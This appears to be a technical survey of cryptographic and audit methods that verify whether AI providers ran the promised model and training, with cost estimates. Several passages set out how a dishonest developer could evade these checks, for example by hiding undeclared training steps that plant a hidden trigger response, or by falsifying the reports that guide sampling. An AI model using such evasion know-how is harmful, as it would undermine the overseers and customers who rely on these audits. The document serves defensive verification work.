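The provider would need 200 proofs to check every token of a 200-token answer this way. Even in full batches, these would take about half an hour on an H100 and occupy 3.8 gigabytes. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply in one proof, which makes it practical to prove whole replies. However, it doesn't require each token to be the highest-scoring one, so the provider has some freedom over the wording.

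FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, which most chat services use to vary their answers, and it accepts a shortened reply as complete. If the model wrote "The fee is £5 a day, up to £50 a month", a provider could deliver only "The fee is £5 a day" and still have a valid proof.

*Sable* covers the whole reply, including the rule for when to stop. If the provider samples tokens at random, the proof also shows that it used a particular random seed. The seed depends on a number the client supplies, so the provider can't keep generating answers until it gets one it prefers. *Sable* can prove up to 16,384 tokens, compared with FlashProve's 1,024, though a forty-page loan contract would probably be too long for either.

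FlashProve has the stronger guarantees about the protocol itself. Its developers used Lean to prove completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge. Constantin reports that they did this partly because Claude had helped build the system, and Claude's choices can be hard to audit. FlashProve has two verifiers, a fast one in C++ for everyday use and a slow one in Lean for reference. Pogorelec explains that the Lean proofs establish that the slow verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The C++ verifier agreed with the slow one on every test proof, but has no such guarantee.

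The prover is also unverified. A mistake in it can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could expose the weights, because hiding them depends on the prover adding its random numbers correctly. For a company that keeps its weights secret, this may be the more worrying gap.

### Proof size, checking time and memory

FlashProve's proof for one request is 18.78 megabytes, and the client also downloads a 6.5-megabyte commitment once. *Sable*'s proof for 4,096 tokens is about 141 megabytes, down from about 377 in an earlier design. FlashProve's proof covers a quarter as many tokens, so *Sable*'s is only about twice as large per token. If the bank's provider proved a million requests a day and kept all the proofs, it would store about 19 terabytes a day with FlashProve and 141 with *Sable*.

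zkLLM's much shorter proofs rely on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. FlashProve relies on hash functions, and Anthropic expects it to withstand quantum attacks.

Both newer systems take a similar time to check a proof. *Sable* checks the 4,096-token proof in 19 seconds on one processor core, and the largest cases in up to 56 seconds. FlashProve takes 21 seconds on one thread and 17 seconds on 24 threads. An auditor with many proofs can therefore check them faster by giving each thread a separate proof, if memory allows, than by using all 24 threads on one proof at a time.

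A verifier can check the proof without the model's weights or a graphics processor. Checking doesn't save time, though, because a graphics processor can compute 4,096 tokens with Qwen2.5-32B in about two seconds.

The prover also needs a lot of ordinary memory. Pogorelec puts FlashProve's requirement at about 290 gigabytes. *Sable* gives about 260 gigabytes for FlashProve and at most 188 for its own prover. FlashProve also uses 24 processor cores. An overhead figure that counts only time on graphics processors leaves out both the memory and these cores.

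Set-up adds little time by comparison. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to the model's weights, and that commitment covers at most 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests. A single H100 running continuously would need almost five years to get through that many.

### The accuracy lost to integer arithmetic

Both systems require the provider to serve an integer version of the model, so verification may make the model less accurate.

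On WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, *Sable*'s integer version of Qwen2.5-32B predicted the same next token as the ordinary 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. *Sable* attributes about a third of the loss to storing attention queries and keys as 8-bit numbers.

A different token isn't necessarily a worse one, since the model may have two almost equally good continuations. The integer versions of two newer Qwen models also scored close to the originals on actual tasks, within 1.6 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A better way of scaling the queries and keys removed 53% of the perplexity gap on Qwen3-30B-A3B and 23% on Qwen3-32B, without adding any work to the proof.

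FlashProve's chosen token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of WikiText-2 passages and 9.4% on another. These rates are lower than *Sable*'s 13.7%, but the two systems used different models. FlashProve starts from weights that a third party had reduced to 4 bits, which may account for some of the differing tokens. Its developers didn't test it on tasks like MMLU, so its effect on answer quality is less clear.

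### Proving the floating-point computation instead

Song's FlashProve-Next, which is independent of Anthropic despite its name, would avoid this loss by checking samples of the server's own floating-point computation. Its main results fall well short of the verification for "production" services described in its full title.

The largest model with a proof at one of the prover's stated security levels has 0.6 billion parameters. This proof took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, almost five times as long as *Sable* took for a model more than fifty times larger. It used the weaker of two security levels, at which the probability of accepting a false result is up to one in a million, rather than one in a trillion. The argument that this version of the prover hides the model's weights is still incomplete.

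The results on larger models are much more limited. A run on a 4-billion-parameter model used development settings with few samples. With four samples, a provider that got half of its computation wrong would still pass one time in sixteen. A run on a 30-billion-parameter model took 1.49 seconds, but it proved only one of six parts of the full statement and left the sampled weights public.

Sampling should become more attractive as models grow, because the prover works only on the sampled parts. But the amount of proving work also depends on how much cheating the bank will tolerate. Song estimates that lowering the tolerated share of wrong computation from the default of one half to a tenth would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the proving work by about 6.6.

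The evidence that honest responses rarely fail verification is encouraging but limited. Song found no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of matrix computation. By the usual statistical rule for zero observed failures, the true rate could be as high as about one in 600,000 blocks. If each proof sampled a hundred blocks, as many as one honest response in 6,000 could fail, compared with Song's target of about one in a million. Confidence in meeting that target therefore depends more on the mathematical bounds on rounding error, and on the chip's software respecting them, than on these tests.

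### Why the overhead figures cannot be ranked

Much of the difference in overhead between *Sable* (41 to 50 times) and FlashProve (72 to 94 times) comes from their baselines.

FlashProve's baseline is vLLM, a widely used serving program, running an 8-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick. The reported overheads imply that vLLM processed about 8,000 to 10,500 tokens a second on each H100, or 130 to 170 trillion multiplications by weights a second. *Sable*'s engine processed about 2,000 tokens a second, or roughly 65 trillion multiplications. If that engine had matched vLLM's rate, *Sable*'s overhead would have been about 90 to 120. The two systems ran on different graphics processors, so hardware may explain some of the difference in speed.

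There is still a good argument for *Sable*'s choice of baseline, because its engine computes exactly the integer function that the proof covers, and the provider has to run this function anyway. FlashProve's baseline shows what a provider spends today, but vLLM's floating-point answers are not always the ones that FlashProve can prove. Song objects to integer provers for this reason.

Song also points out that FlashProve's baseline covers only prefill, the stage in which a server processes a whole prompt at once. Generating a reply takes more processor time per token because the server must run the model again for each new token. *Sable*'s baseline must also process tokens in parallel, because to generate 2,000 tokens a second one at a time, a processor would have to read about 33 gigabytes of weights 2,000 times a second, far beyond the speed of current memory.

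Both overheads are therefore too high as estimates for services that write long replies. If generating a token takes five times as much processor time as reading one, a request with 512 tokens of prompt and 512 of reply would take three times as long to serve as prefill on all 1,024 tokens, and an overhead of 72 would fall to 24. The published figures are more accurate for services that mostly read long documents and give short answers. A provider using the earlier budget rule, f ≤ b / H, should measure H on its own mix of requests.

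Comparisons can also make FlashProve look slower than it is. *Maverick* (2026), a verification system that shares its name with Meta's model, quotes FlashProve's time of 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt. That is the time for a single request. In a batch of 24, each request takes about 9 seconds. *Maverick* still has an advantage over batched FlashProve, because its server does no work beyond ordinary inference. The client does the checking and evaluates part of the model itself, using up to 7 gigabytes of memory. A provider that keeps its weights secret might not want to share that part.

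Proving time per parameter and token avoids the problem of baselines, and on this measure the systems are surprisingly close. FlashProve needs about 0.6 seconds in batches, and *Sable* needs 0.5 to 0.7 on Qwen2.5-32B. But the measure doesn't account for differences in hardware, text length and what each proof covers. *Sable*'s longest proofs spend about half their work on attention, which makes up much less of the work at FlashProve's 1,024 tokens, and FlashProve's times include hiding the weights.

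### The price per million tokens

*Sable* puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, or about $15.60 per million tokens, using public rental prices for its graphics processor. This implies a rental price of about $2.50 an hour. Proving four such requests together would reduce the cost to about $10.70 per million tokens. Proving a single sequence of 16,384 tokens would cost about $16.80 per million.

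At the same rental price, computing the tokens in *Sable*'s own engine costs 31 to 38 cents per million. Customers normally pay more because the provider also has to cover idle hardware, staff and profit. If a provider charged $1 per million tokens, adding a proof at cost would raise the price to $16.60, or about 17 times as much, even though proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing.

FlashProve needs about 2.5 hours on an H100 to prove a million tokens in batches of 24. At $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $6.20, compared with 7 to 9 cents for vLLM to read the same tokens. Proving them without batching would cost about $40. FlashProve has the higher overhead but the lower price per token, mainly because Llama 4 Maverick uses half as many parameters per token as Qwen2.5-32B.

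The cost of checking an answer depends even more on which check the provider uses. Each FlashProve proof costs about 0.64 cents in a full batch. The default check needs one proof per token, so verifying all 200 tokens of an answer would cost about $1.28. The optional check would need only one proof for the whole answer.

Answering a million requests a day, each 4,096 tokens long, would cost the bank $1,300 to $1,600 in computation, and proving the answers with *Sable* would cost about $64,000. Proving only a thousand of them would cost $64. A customer signing a loan agreement might pay 6.4 cents for a proof, but few would pay that to prove an answer about overdraft fees that costs about a seventh of a cent to compute.

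## What it costs to prove a training run

None of these proofs covers how the provider obtained the model's weights. Suppose the bank pays its provider to fine-tune the model on 20,000 past conversations with customers. If the provider saves money by using only half of them, its proofs of later answers will still be valid. Governments that set rules for large training runs have a similar problem, because they have to rely on what developers report.

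A training run repeats one step many times. In each step, the developer's machines run the model on a batch of text, measure the loss (how badly the model predicted the text), work out how each weight affected the loss, and adjust the weights slightly. A proof of training has to show that the run began with the committed starting weights, that every batch came from the committed data in the declared order, that every update followed the declared rules, and that each later step started from the weights the previous step produced.

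### Why a step is harder to prove than an answer

For every matrix product in the forward pass, the backward pass has two more. One carries the error back to the previous layer, and the other determines how the weights should change. The optimiser, which turns these results into weight updates, adds work for every weight. For each weight, Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages and computes a square root and a division. An inference prover handles square roots only when it normalises a row.

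Training also changes the weights, so a commitment to them is out of date after one step. In *zkLLMPoT*, committing to a model takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters on one graphics processor. At that rate, the commitment alone would take 14 to 16 hours of processor time per step for a model with 405 billion parameters. Hashing the weights is much faster, but a long run may still require it at 100,000 steps or more. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that training is often randomised, so the proof also has to cover the source of the random numbers.

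Rounding causes more trouble in training than in inference, because thousands of chips add up their results and the total depends on the order of addition. A provider can avoid the problem by serving an integer version of a finished model, but a developer would have to train in integers from the start, and no leading developer uses integers throughout training.

### Measurements from fine-tuning

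Researchers have proved complete training steps only for small networks. Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes 882 seconds to prove each step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. For language models, researchers have turned to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices, called adapters.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved the forward pass, backward pass and update of single LoRA steps on models with up to 13 billion parameters. When Xia and colleagues ran this prover on a 7-billion-parameter model, proving a step took 38 seconds with 64 tokens and 253 seconds with 2,048. Opening the original weights took about 11.5 seconds in both cases, while opening the intermediate values rose from 6 to 55 seconds.

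Xia and colleagues report that proving a training step takes 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as running it, but this is probably too high. The larger figure implies that the step itself took 23 milliseconds. Running 2,048 tokens forwards and backwards through 7 billion weights takes about 57 trillion operations, which would take their graphics processor at least 180 milliseconds at its peak speed. The overhead for the whole model is therefore at most about 1,400 times, consistent with the rough figure of 1,000 that they cite from the prover's developers. The prover uses the lookup argument from zkLLM, so some later improvements in inference proofs may also apply to it.

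*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving one training step takes 16.8 seconds for a small adapter and 31.2 seconds for one twice the size. Its method can combine the proofs of 10,000 steps into one 2.6-megabyte proof, which a laptop checks in about an eighth of a second. If each of the bank's 20,000 conversations took one step, proving a single pass through them with the smaller adapter would take about 93 hours and cost less than $1,000 on four graphics processors at $2.50 an hour each. The bank could reasonably pay this once, although Xia and colleagues list the size of the model behind these timings as not reported.

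### Testing the finished model instead

*zkLLMPoT* avoids the computation needed to prove every training step by instead proving how the finished model performs on test texts. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss, and the range of acceptable results. The developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then runs the model on the texts and proves that the committed weights give the stated result.

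The proof covers the forward pass and the final measure. It leaves out the backward pass, the optimiser and the training data, so its cost doesn't depend on how long the training took. Despite the system's name, this is a proof of testing in the sense introduced earlier. A developer who used forbidden data, or ten times the declared amount of computation, could still pass. The result can sometimes give indirect evidence about training, since an unusually low loss on one text suggests that the text was in the training data.

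For a challenge of 512 tokens, proving time rises from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds as models grow 104-fold, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. It grows more slowly than the model because much of it is spent on softmax, whose proving time doesn't depend directly on the number of weights. On models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, softmax takes 56% to 64% of the time, while the matrix products with the weights take only 4 to 6 seconds.

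These times are sums of separate benchmarks on synthetic numbers, some of them interpolated, rather than timings of a complete proof about a real model. They are also slow by current standards. The 13-billion-parameter result works out to about 20 seconds per billion parameters per 1,000 tokens, while the best inference provers in late 2026 take 0.5 to 0.7 seconds. An auditor who wanted this kind of test might do better to adapt one of those provers.

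### Recording the run and proving samples of it

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a way to check the training run itself. Their design records the run at every step but generates proofs only when an auditor asks for them.

1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a full description of the procedure. It then proves one complete step on examples the auditor picks.
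2. During training, the chips hash six arrays of intermediate values in every layer at every step. A device on the network cables hashes the traffic between machines, which makes it harder for the developer to invent a consistent record of a run that never happened.
3. Once the record is final, the auditor reveals a random seed that selects the steps to check. The auditor committed to this seed before training, so neither side can influence the choice.
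4. The developer repeats each selected step from stored weights and proves that the results match the record.

The description of the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, stays private. This is an advance on the proofs of training reviewed in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), which reveal it.

The prover would check the chips' floating-point arithmetic, including the rounding, which would take about 90 equations per multiplication and addition. Freivalds' check doesn't work because it compares two results that are rounded in different orders, so a correctly computed product can fail. The prover instead recalculates 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each matrix product. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the probability of missing them all is about 10<sup>−20</sup>. But a typical product in the example has 33.5 million entries,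 and if only a hundred are wrong, the probability of finding one is 1.4%.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that recording would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run for a model with 405 billion parameters, but most of the design has not been built.

| Part of the design | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chips add in a fixed order | 1.6–8.2% more training time | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
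| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% more training time | Estimated |
| Keeping the weights from the last 100 steps | 81 terabytes, under 0.1% of the budget | Calculated |
| Hashing network traffic | No slowdown of training | Assumed; matching traffic to the record is an open problem |
| Proving one step | 7 hours on 1,024 graphics processors, about $14,000 | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |
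| Proving a full language model's backward pass in floating point | None | Never demonstrated |

Even the measured slowdown may not hold for the largest runs. It was 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens but 8.2% with 8,192, and longer texts would probably increase it further. Large runs also split single matrix products across several chips. The settings that made this step reproducible cut the bandwidth between chips by 64% to 89%, and the 2% to 10% estimate doesn't include this loss. For comparison, Xia and colleagues cite a fine-tuning system that slowed training by 11% to 36%. It records intermediate values and later replays samples in trusted hardware.

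The estimate for proving a step also looks optimistic. If the run has 100,000 steps, each costs about $1,000, so a $14,000 proof costs only 14 times as much as the step itself. But the estimate assumes matrices for 2,048 tokens, while each step would process about 156 million tokens. Checking the whole batch could take far more work, depending on how the auditor samples it.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, by mid-2029. They list 13 open problems and consider the backward pass the riskiest, because a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign. The first version would exclude mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and runs spread over several data centres, which are all increasingly common at the frontier.

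### The budget for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations

A US executive order, revoked in 2025, set its threshold for oversight at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Suppose a run of this size has 100,000 equal steps of 10<sup>21</sup> operations each, and the developer is willing to use another 5% of the run's computation on proofs. With an overhead of 50, the developer can prove at most a thousandth of the run, or 100 steps, under the earlier rule f ≤ b / H.

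Only inference provers have reached an overhead of 50, so it is a generous assumption for training. At 1,400, the upper estimate for LoRA, the same budget covers three or four steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an earlier estimate of about 500,000 from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, at which the budget would cover only a hundredth of one step. They describe their own overhead as about five orders of magnitude lower, but this compares the overhead of recording a run with that of proving all of it. Their example budget of $326,000 for proofs covers ten full steps, along with thousands of smaller checks on single operations and layers.

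### What an unproved step could hide

With 100 steps proved out of 100,000, the chance of catching a dishonest developer depends on how many steps it altered.

| Altered steps | Chance that the auditor checks at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

The record fixes the weights before and after each step, but if nobody checks one of the updates, the new weights could come from a much longer, undeclared run. Every later step would then be computed correctly and pass. An auditor could make this substitution harder by opening a few hundred weights before and after every step, because a normal update changes most weights only slightly. The auditor would be much less likely to notice fifty ordinary-looking steps on undeclared text, which might teach the model a hidden response to some phrase.

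Limits on computation are easier to enforce. A developer that trains on ten times the declared data must use undeclared text in nine batches out of ten, so two random checks catch it 99% of the time. Extra steps would be visible in the network traffic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a computation limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000, compared with $7 million to $14 million for 500 to 1,000 full-step proofs. None of these checks would find a separate run on undeclared chips.

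A check can fail even if the developer didn't cheat. Chips occasionally make silent errors, and a run of 10 million processor-hours might have 100 to 1,000 of them. If each spoiled a different step, a sample of 100 steps would contain up to one spoiled step on average. Auditors would need a way to tell these errors from deliberate changes, which is another of the 13 open problems.

### Proofs and other means for international agreements

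Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that states can't make credible agreements on frontier AI without technical verification, and that the tools must exist before negotiations begin. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 without a verification regime, as a warning. They object to relying on special hardware because a few companies control the designs and new verification chips would take six to ten years to deploy.

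Other papers focus more on hardware and re-running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers Confidential Computing, a form of trusted hardware, potentially very useful for such agreements. Some current AI chips already support it, so the objection about development time applies mainly to new designs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes re-running parts of a training run in a data centre that both sides trust, which could check practically everything about the run, including the model's architecture and data. It also suggests having chips save occasional snapshots of their share of the weights, a feature it expects to take one to five years to develop.

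Re-running a step takes about as much compute as the original step, so the same 5% budget would cover about 5,000 of the 100,000 steps, compared with 100 for proofs. The auditor would then have a 92% chance of checking at least one of fifty altered steps, compared with 5% for proofs. But the states would first have to agree on a data centre, and the developer would have to hand over its data and training procedure. A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer keep both secret.

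## Auditing after the answer has been released

An auditor can spend weeks on a single training run, but the bank's provider answers a million requests a day, and few customers would wait even a minute for a proof. An asynchronous audit avoids the wait by releasing every answer immediately and checking some of them later.

The idea is older than language models. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *The Efficient Server Audit Problem, Deduplicated Re-execution, and the Web*, considered a company that runs a web application on a cloud it doesn't trust. A device at the edge of the company's network records all requests and responses, and the cloud supplies logs, which may be false. The auditor later re-executes every request, grouping those that take the same path through the program and carrying out identical instructions only once per group. The audit was 5.6 to 10.9 times faster than plain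 re-execution, and the server did about 10% more work. The auditor also had to keep a copy of the server's stored data.

Auditors of language models can share less computation between questions, because different questions produce different numbers at almost every step. They therefore save computation mainly by checking a sample.

### The five steps and their costs

1. The provider records the request, the full answer, the model version, the random seed and anything else needed to repeat the computation. It hashes this record as a commitment.
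2. It releases the answer, with the hash as a receipt. At the end of the day it combines all the hashes in a Merkle tree and publishes the single hash at the top.
3. Someone draws random numbers that select the answers to check.
4. The auditor re-runs the selected answers, or the provider proves them.
5. If a result doesn't match the record, the auditor investigates.

The provider must publish its record before the random numbers that select the sample are known. If it knew the sample in advance, it could behave honestly on those answers alone. If it could prepare several versions of the record and choose which to publish after seeing the numbers, it could pick one in which the sample misses every false answer. A public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at fixed times, prevents this if both sides agree beforehand which number to use.

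The record must also be complete, since an auditor can't sample an answer that the provider left out. The bank can test this by looking up its receipts in the published tree, which takes about 20 hashes per receipt for a million answers.

The table gives rough costs for a million answers a day of 4,096 tokens each, using the prices calculated earlier for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Step | Daily cost | Grows with |
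|---|---|---|
| Hashing the records | 32 megabytes of hashes, under a minute of processor time | Traffic |
| Storing the text | About 16 gigabytes | Traffic and how long the provider keeps it |
| Drawing the sample | Negligible | |
| Re-running 300 answers | About 40 cents, on a machine as busy as the server | Sample size and answer length |
| Proving 300 answers with *Sable* | About $19 and 42 gigabytes of proofs | Sample size and answer length |
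| Investigating mismatches | Staff time | Sample size and the rate of false alarms |

Keeping the model's intermediate values would take far more space. A 7-billion-parameter model produces about 50 million of them for a 64-token text, or 100 megabytes at 16 bits each. A million such texts a day would fill 100 terabytes. Storing the inputs and repeating the computation when the auditor asks takes much less space, but the repeat must give the same numbers.

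### What a random sample can find

Suppose a share f of the answers is false, meaning that the promised model didn't produce them. An answer picked at random is genuine with probability 1 − f. The chance that s independent picks all land on genuine answers is (1 − f)<sup>s</sup>, so the audit finds at least one false answer with probability

1 − (1 − f)<sup>s</sup>.

With f = 1% and s = 300, (0.99)<sup>300</sup> is about 0.05, so the audit succeeds about 95% of the time. The formula doesn't depend on the volume of traffic, so a sample of 300 is as informative about ten million answers as about a hundred thousand.

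*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper) tabulates this probability for cases where 1% and 0.1% of answers are false. The last column here applies the same formula to one false answer in a million.

| Samples | 1% false | 0.1% false | One in a million false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
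| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 99.995% | 1% |

If a fraction f of the answers are false, an auditor needs about 3/f random samples for a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided the sample is a small share of the total. Widespread cheating can therefore be caught with few checks, but rare errors require very many. If the bank's provider gives one false answer a day among a million, the auditor would have to check 950,000 answers for a 95% chance of finding it. An auditor who checks 300 answers and finds none false can be 95% confident that no more than 1% are false, which still allows up to 10,000 false answers a day.

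The chance of detection grows over time if a provider keeps cheating. If an auditor samples 300 answers a day, a provider that falsifies 0.1% of its answers has a 26% chance of being caught on the first day and a 95% chance of being caught within ten days. A provider that cheats only once, on a valuable request, faces a small risk that further days of auditing do not increase.

Audits can still deter cheating where the gains are small. If each answer costs about a seventh of a cent to compute, a provider that skipped the computation for 1% of answers would save about $14 a day and have a 95% chance of being caught on the first day. If it skipped the computation for every answer, it would save about $1,400 a day, and the first sample would expose it. But someone who wanted to change a single answer about a large loan might have much more to gain.

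The formula assumes that checking a false answer always reveals the error. If a check reveals it only with probability c, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − cf)<sup>s</sup>, and the auditor needs 1/c times as many samples.

### Re-running parts of a fine-tuning job

When the bank pays for fine-tuning, the auditor samples training steps instead of answers. A step is harder to re-run on its own than an answer, because it starts from the weights and optimiser values that all the earlier steps produced. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) measured how much extra work this causes.

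The ReplayAudit system hashes a record of every training step, including the batch of text, the resulting state, the reported loss and the size of the weight update. It also saves the complete state every five steps. After the run ends and the provider seals the records, the auditor picks steps at random, loads the last state saved before each one, and re-runs the training from there. For example, to check step 19, the auditor loads the state after step 15 and repeats steps 16 to 19.

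Saving the state more often would shorten the re-runs but take more storage. With LoRA, only the small adapters change, so a saved state for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 61 megabytes. Training on the bank's 20,000 conversations 32 at a time would take 625 steps, and the saved states would fill less than 8 gigabytes.

In one test, Xia and colleagues planted three faults in a 100-step training run on a model of this size: a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven, and then rejected step 35, where the provider had reported an update size of zero and the re-run gave 0.085. Checking these eight steps meant re-running 34 steps, counting repeats, and took 145 seconds, or 40% of the 363 seconds the training itself took.

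ReplayAudit is designed to reduce this work by sampling suspicious steps more often. It ranks the steps by how unusual their reported loss changes and update sizes are, takes about 80% of the sample from the top 15%, and draws the rest from the other steps. The table compares this with uniform sampling on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each sample is just large enough for a 90% chance of picking at least one faulty step.

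| Fault, in a run of 100 steps | Faulty steps in the top 15% | Uniform sample | Guided sample | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high in 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | 49% less |
| Learning rate four times too high in 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | 67% less |
| Update skipped in 5 steps | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | 38% more |

The savings depend on information a real auditor wouldn't have, because the researchers used the known positions of the faults to set the sample sizes. The provider also supplies the figures that guide the sampling, and could falsify them. In runs of 200 steps, when the researchers replaced the reports for the faulty steps with inconspicuous ones, the guided audit needed 92 samples and the uniform audit needed 74. Re-running one of those steps would reveal the false report, but the auditor has to select that step first. Uniform sampling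 is therefore probably safer against a provider that knows the ranking rule.

ReplayAudit gives the auditor full access to the model, the saved states and the training text. The bank already has its own conversations, but a provider with secret weights would need an auditor that both sides trust.

### Getting the same numbers twice

ReplayAudit accepts a step only if the re-run matches the record bit for bit. This requires software that always adds numbers in the same order. With such software, Xia and colleagues reproduced all 2,100 steps they re-ran on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy hardly changed, but training took longer. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the slowdown was 13% for texts of 512 tokens, 26% for 1,024 and 50% for 2,048. Hashing the records and saving the states accounted for less than one percentage point of the slowdown.

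Sampling doesn't reduce this overhead, because the provider has to run every answer with the slower deterministic software before it knows which ones the auditor will pick. If that software slowed the bank's service by 13%, a provider that re-ran one answer in a hundred would use thirteen times as much computation to make answers repeatable as to repeat them.

Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured only 1.6% to 8.2% for training a model of the same size on different chips. Among companies that train models deterministically, DeepSeek describes the overhead as minimal and Thinking Machines puts it at about 5%. These figures suggest that the 50% slowdown is avoidable, at least for training. The largest chat services may not be able to do as well, because they change batch sizes constantly and tune their software for speed.

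Cankaya argues that a provider can keep its fast software if it records everything that determines the order of additions: the chip model, the exact weights, how the model is split across chips, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number. The auditor can then imitate the original order, even on different hardware. The provider would still have to avoid operations whose order depends on which processor finishes first.

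Cankaya demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters, using an emulator not yet optimised for speed. A slow emulator may be acceptable if the auditor re-runs only a small sample of answers. If the auditor re-runs one answer in 10,000, an emulator a hundred times slower than the original service adds only 1% to the total computation.

An auditor can also accept results that are close but not identical. This requires no special software from the provider, but small deliberate changes can go undetected. Xia and colleagues rejected this approach because a dishonest provider could accumulate many such changes over a training run.

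### Checking one path through the model

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol that lets a verifier check an answer without the full weights or enough hardware to hold them, both of which re-running the model requires. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run. The verifier then picks one output value at random, and the provider opens that value, the values in the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights that connect them. The verifier recomputes the output value from these numbers, then picks one of the previous layer's values at random and checks it in the same way, continuing back to the customer's question.

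The path has to reach the question because differences between models can be small in the early layers. Between Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the average mismatch grew from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. Checking one random value in the early layers would be unlikely to reveal which of the two models the provider had used.

Committing to a run of Llama-2-7B takes under 6 milliseconds, while producing a proof with zkLLM takes minutes. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. However, the provider has to make the commitment for every answer the auditor might select. Just reading the model's weights from memory takes about 15 milliseconds on the graphics card in the test, so the commitment could lengthen a short computation by roughly a third.

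The protocol is fast because it gives up most of the soundness of a full proof. If a provider alters a single value in a layer of N values, a random path has a 1/N chance of passing through it. For a layer of 4,096 values, c in the sampling formula would be 1/4,096. If 1% of answers were false, a 95% chance of detection would require checking about 1.2 million paths, and the openings would fill about 4 terabytes.

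There is stronger evidence that the audit can catch the bank's main worry, a provider that secretly runs another model. To evade detection, such a provider would have to invent intermediate values that fit both the promised weights and the false answer. The researchers tried to do this for Llama-2-7B by gradient descent and tested about 3.5 million paths through the results. The mismatch never fell below 0.37, while a successful forgery would need one near zero. However, they tried only a few methods of forgery, and full soundness for language models remains an open problem. The protocol also reveals some of the weights each time the provider opens a path.

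### Settling a dispute about one answer

Someone who re-runs the computation behind an answer and gets a different result knows which answer to challenge. A dispute protocol then lets a referee with very little computing power decide who is right.

Suppose the provider and a challenger have both run the 64-layer model Qwen2.5-32B on the same prompt and got different answers. To find where their computations first diverged, the referee asks both for a hash of their values after layer 32. If the hashes match, they diverged in the second half, and the referee asks about layer 48. Otherwise they diverged in the first half, and the referee asks about layer 16. Six such requests isolate one layer whose input both sides accept and whose output they dispute.

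The same search can continue inside the layer. A run over 4,096 tokens has about 130 trillion multiplications, so 47 halvings are enough to isolate one. The referee does that multiplication and rules against whoever got it wrong. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* includes such a protocol, and the blockchain systems Arbitrum and Optimism use the same method for disputes about transactions.

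That paper's version has two servers compute every answer and assumes that at least one of them is honest. If both give the same false answer, no dispute arises and the customer accepts it. The second server also doubles the computation.

The blockchain systems avoid the doubling by letting a result stand unless someone challenges it before a deadline. This is safe only if an honest challenger re-runs the computation, has the data to do so, and can reach the referee in time. The challenger also needs a reason to keep checking. If it is paid only for finding errors, it earns nothing when the provider is honest but still has the expense of checking. Once it stops checking, the provider can cheat without being caught. The bank could instead pay a fee for each check, but it would then need evidence that the challenger had done the work.

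Keeping the weights secret would rule out most challengers. Rounding can also cause a dispute between two honest parties if their chips add numbers in different orders, and the referee would rule against one of them.

### How many false answers get out first

The exposure window is the time between an answer's release and the point when an error in it would be found. If the auditor draws a sample once a day, an answer may wait up to 24 hours before it can be selected. The check then takes seconds to minutes, plus any time in the queue. If the auditor never selects a false answer, its exposure window has no end.

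If an auditor samples s of the T answers released each day, it selects each false answer with probability s/T, so customers receive an average of T/s false answers by the time the auditor finds the first one. With a million answers and 300 samples a day, that is about 3,300. This average is the same whether the provider falsifies 1% or 0.1% of its answers, but discovery takes ten times as long at 0.1%.

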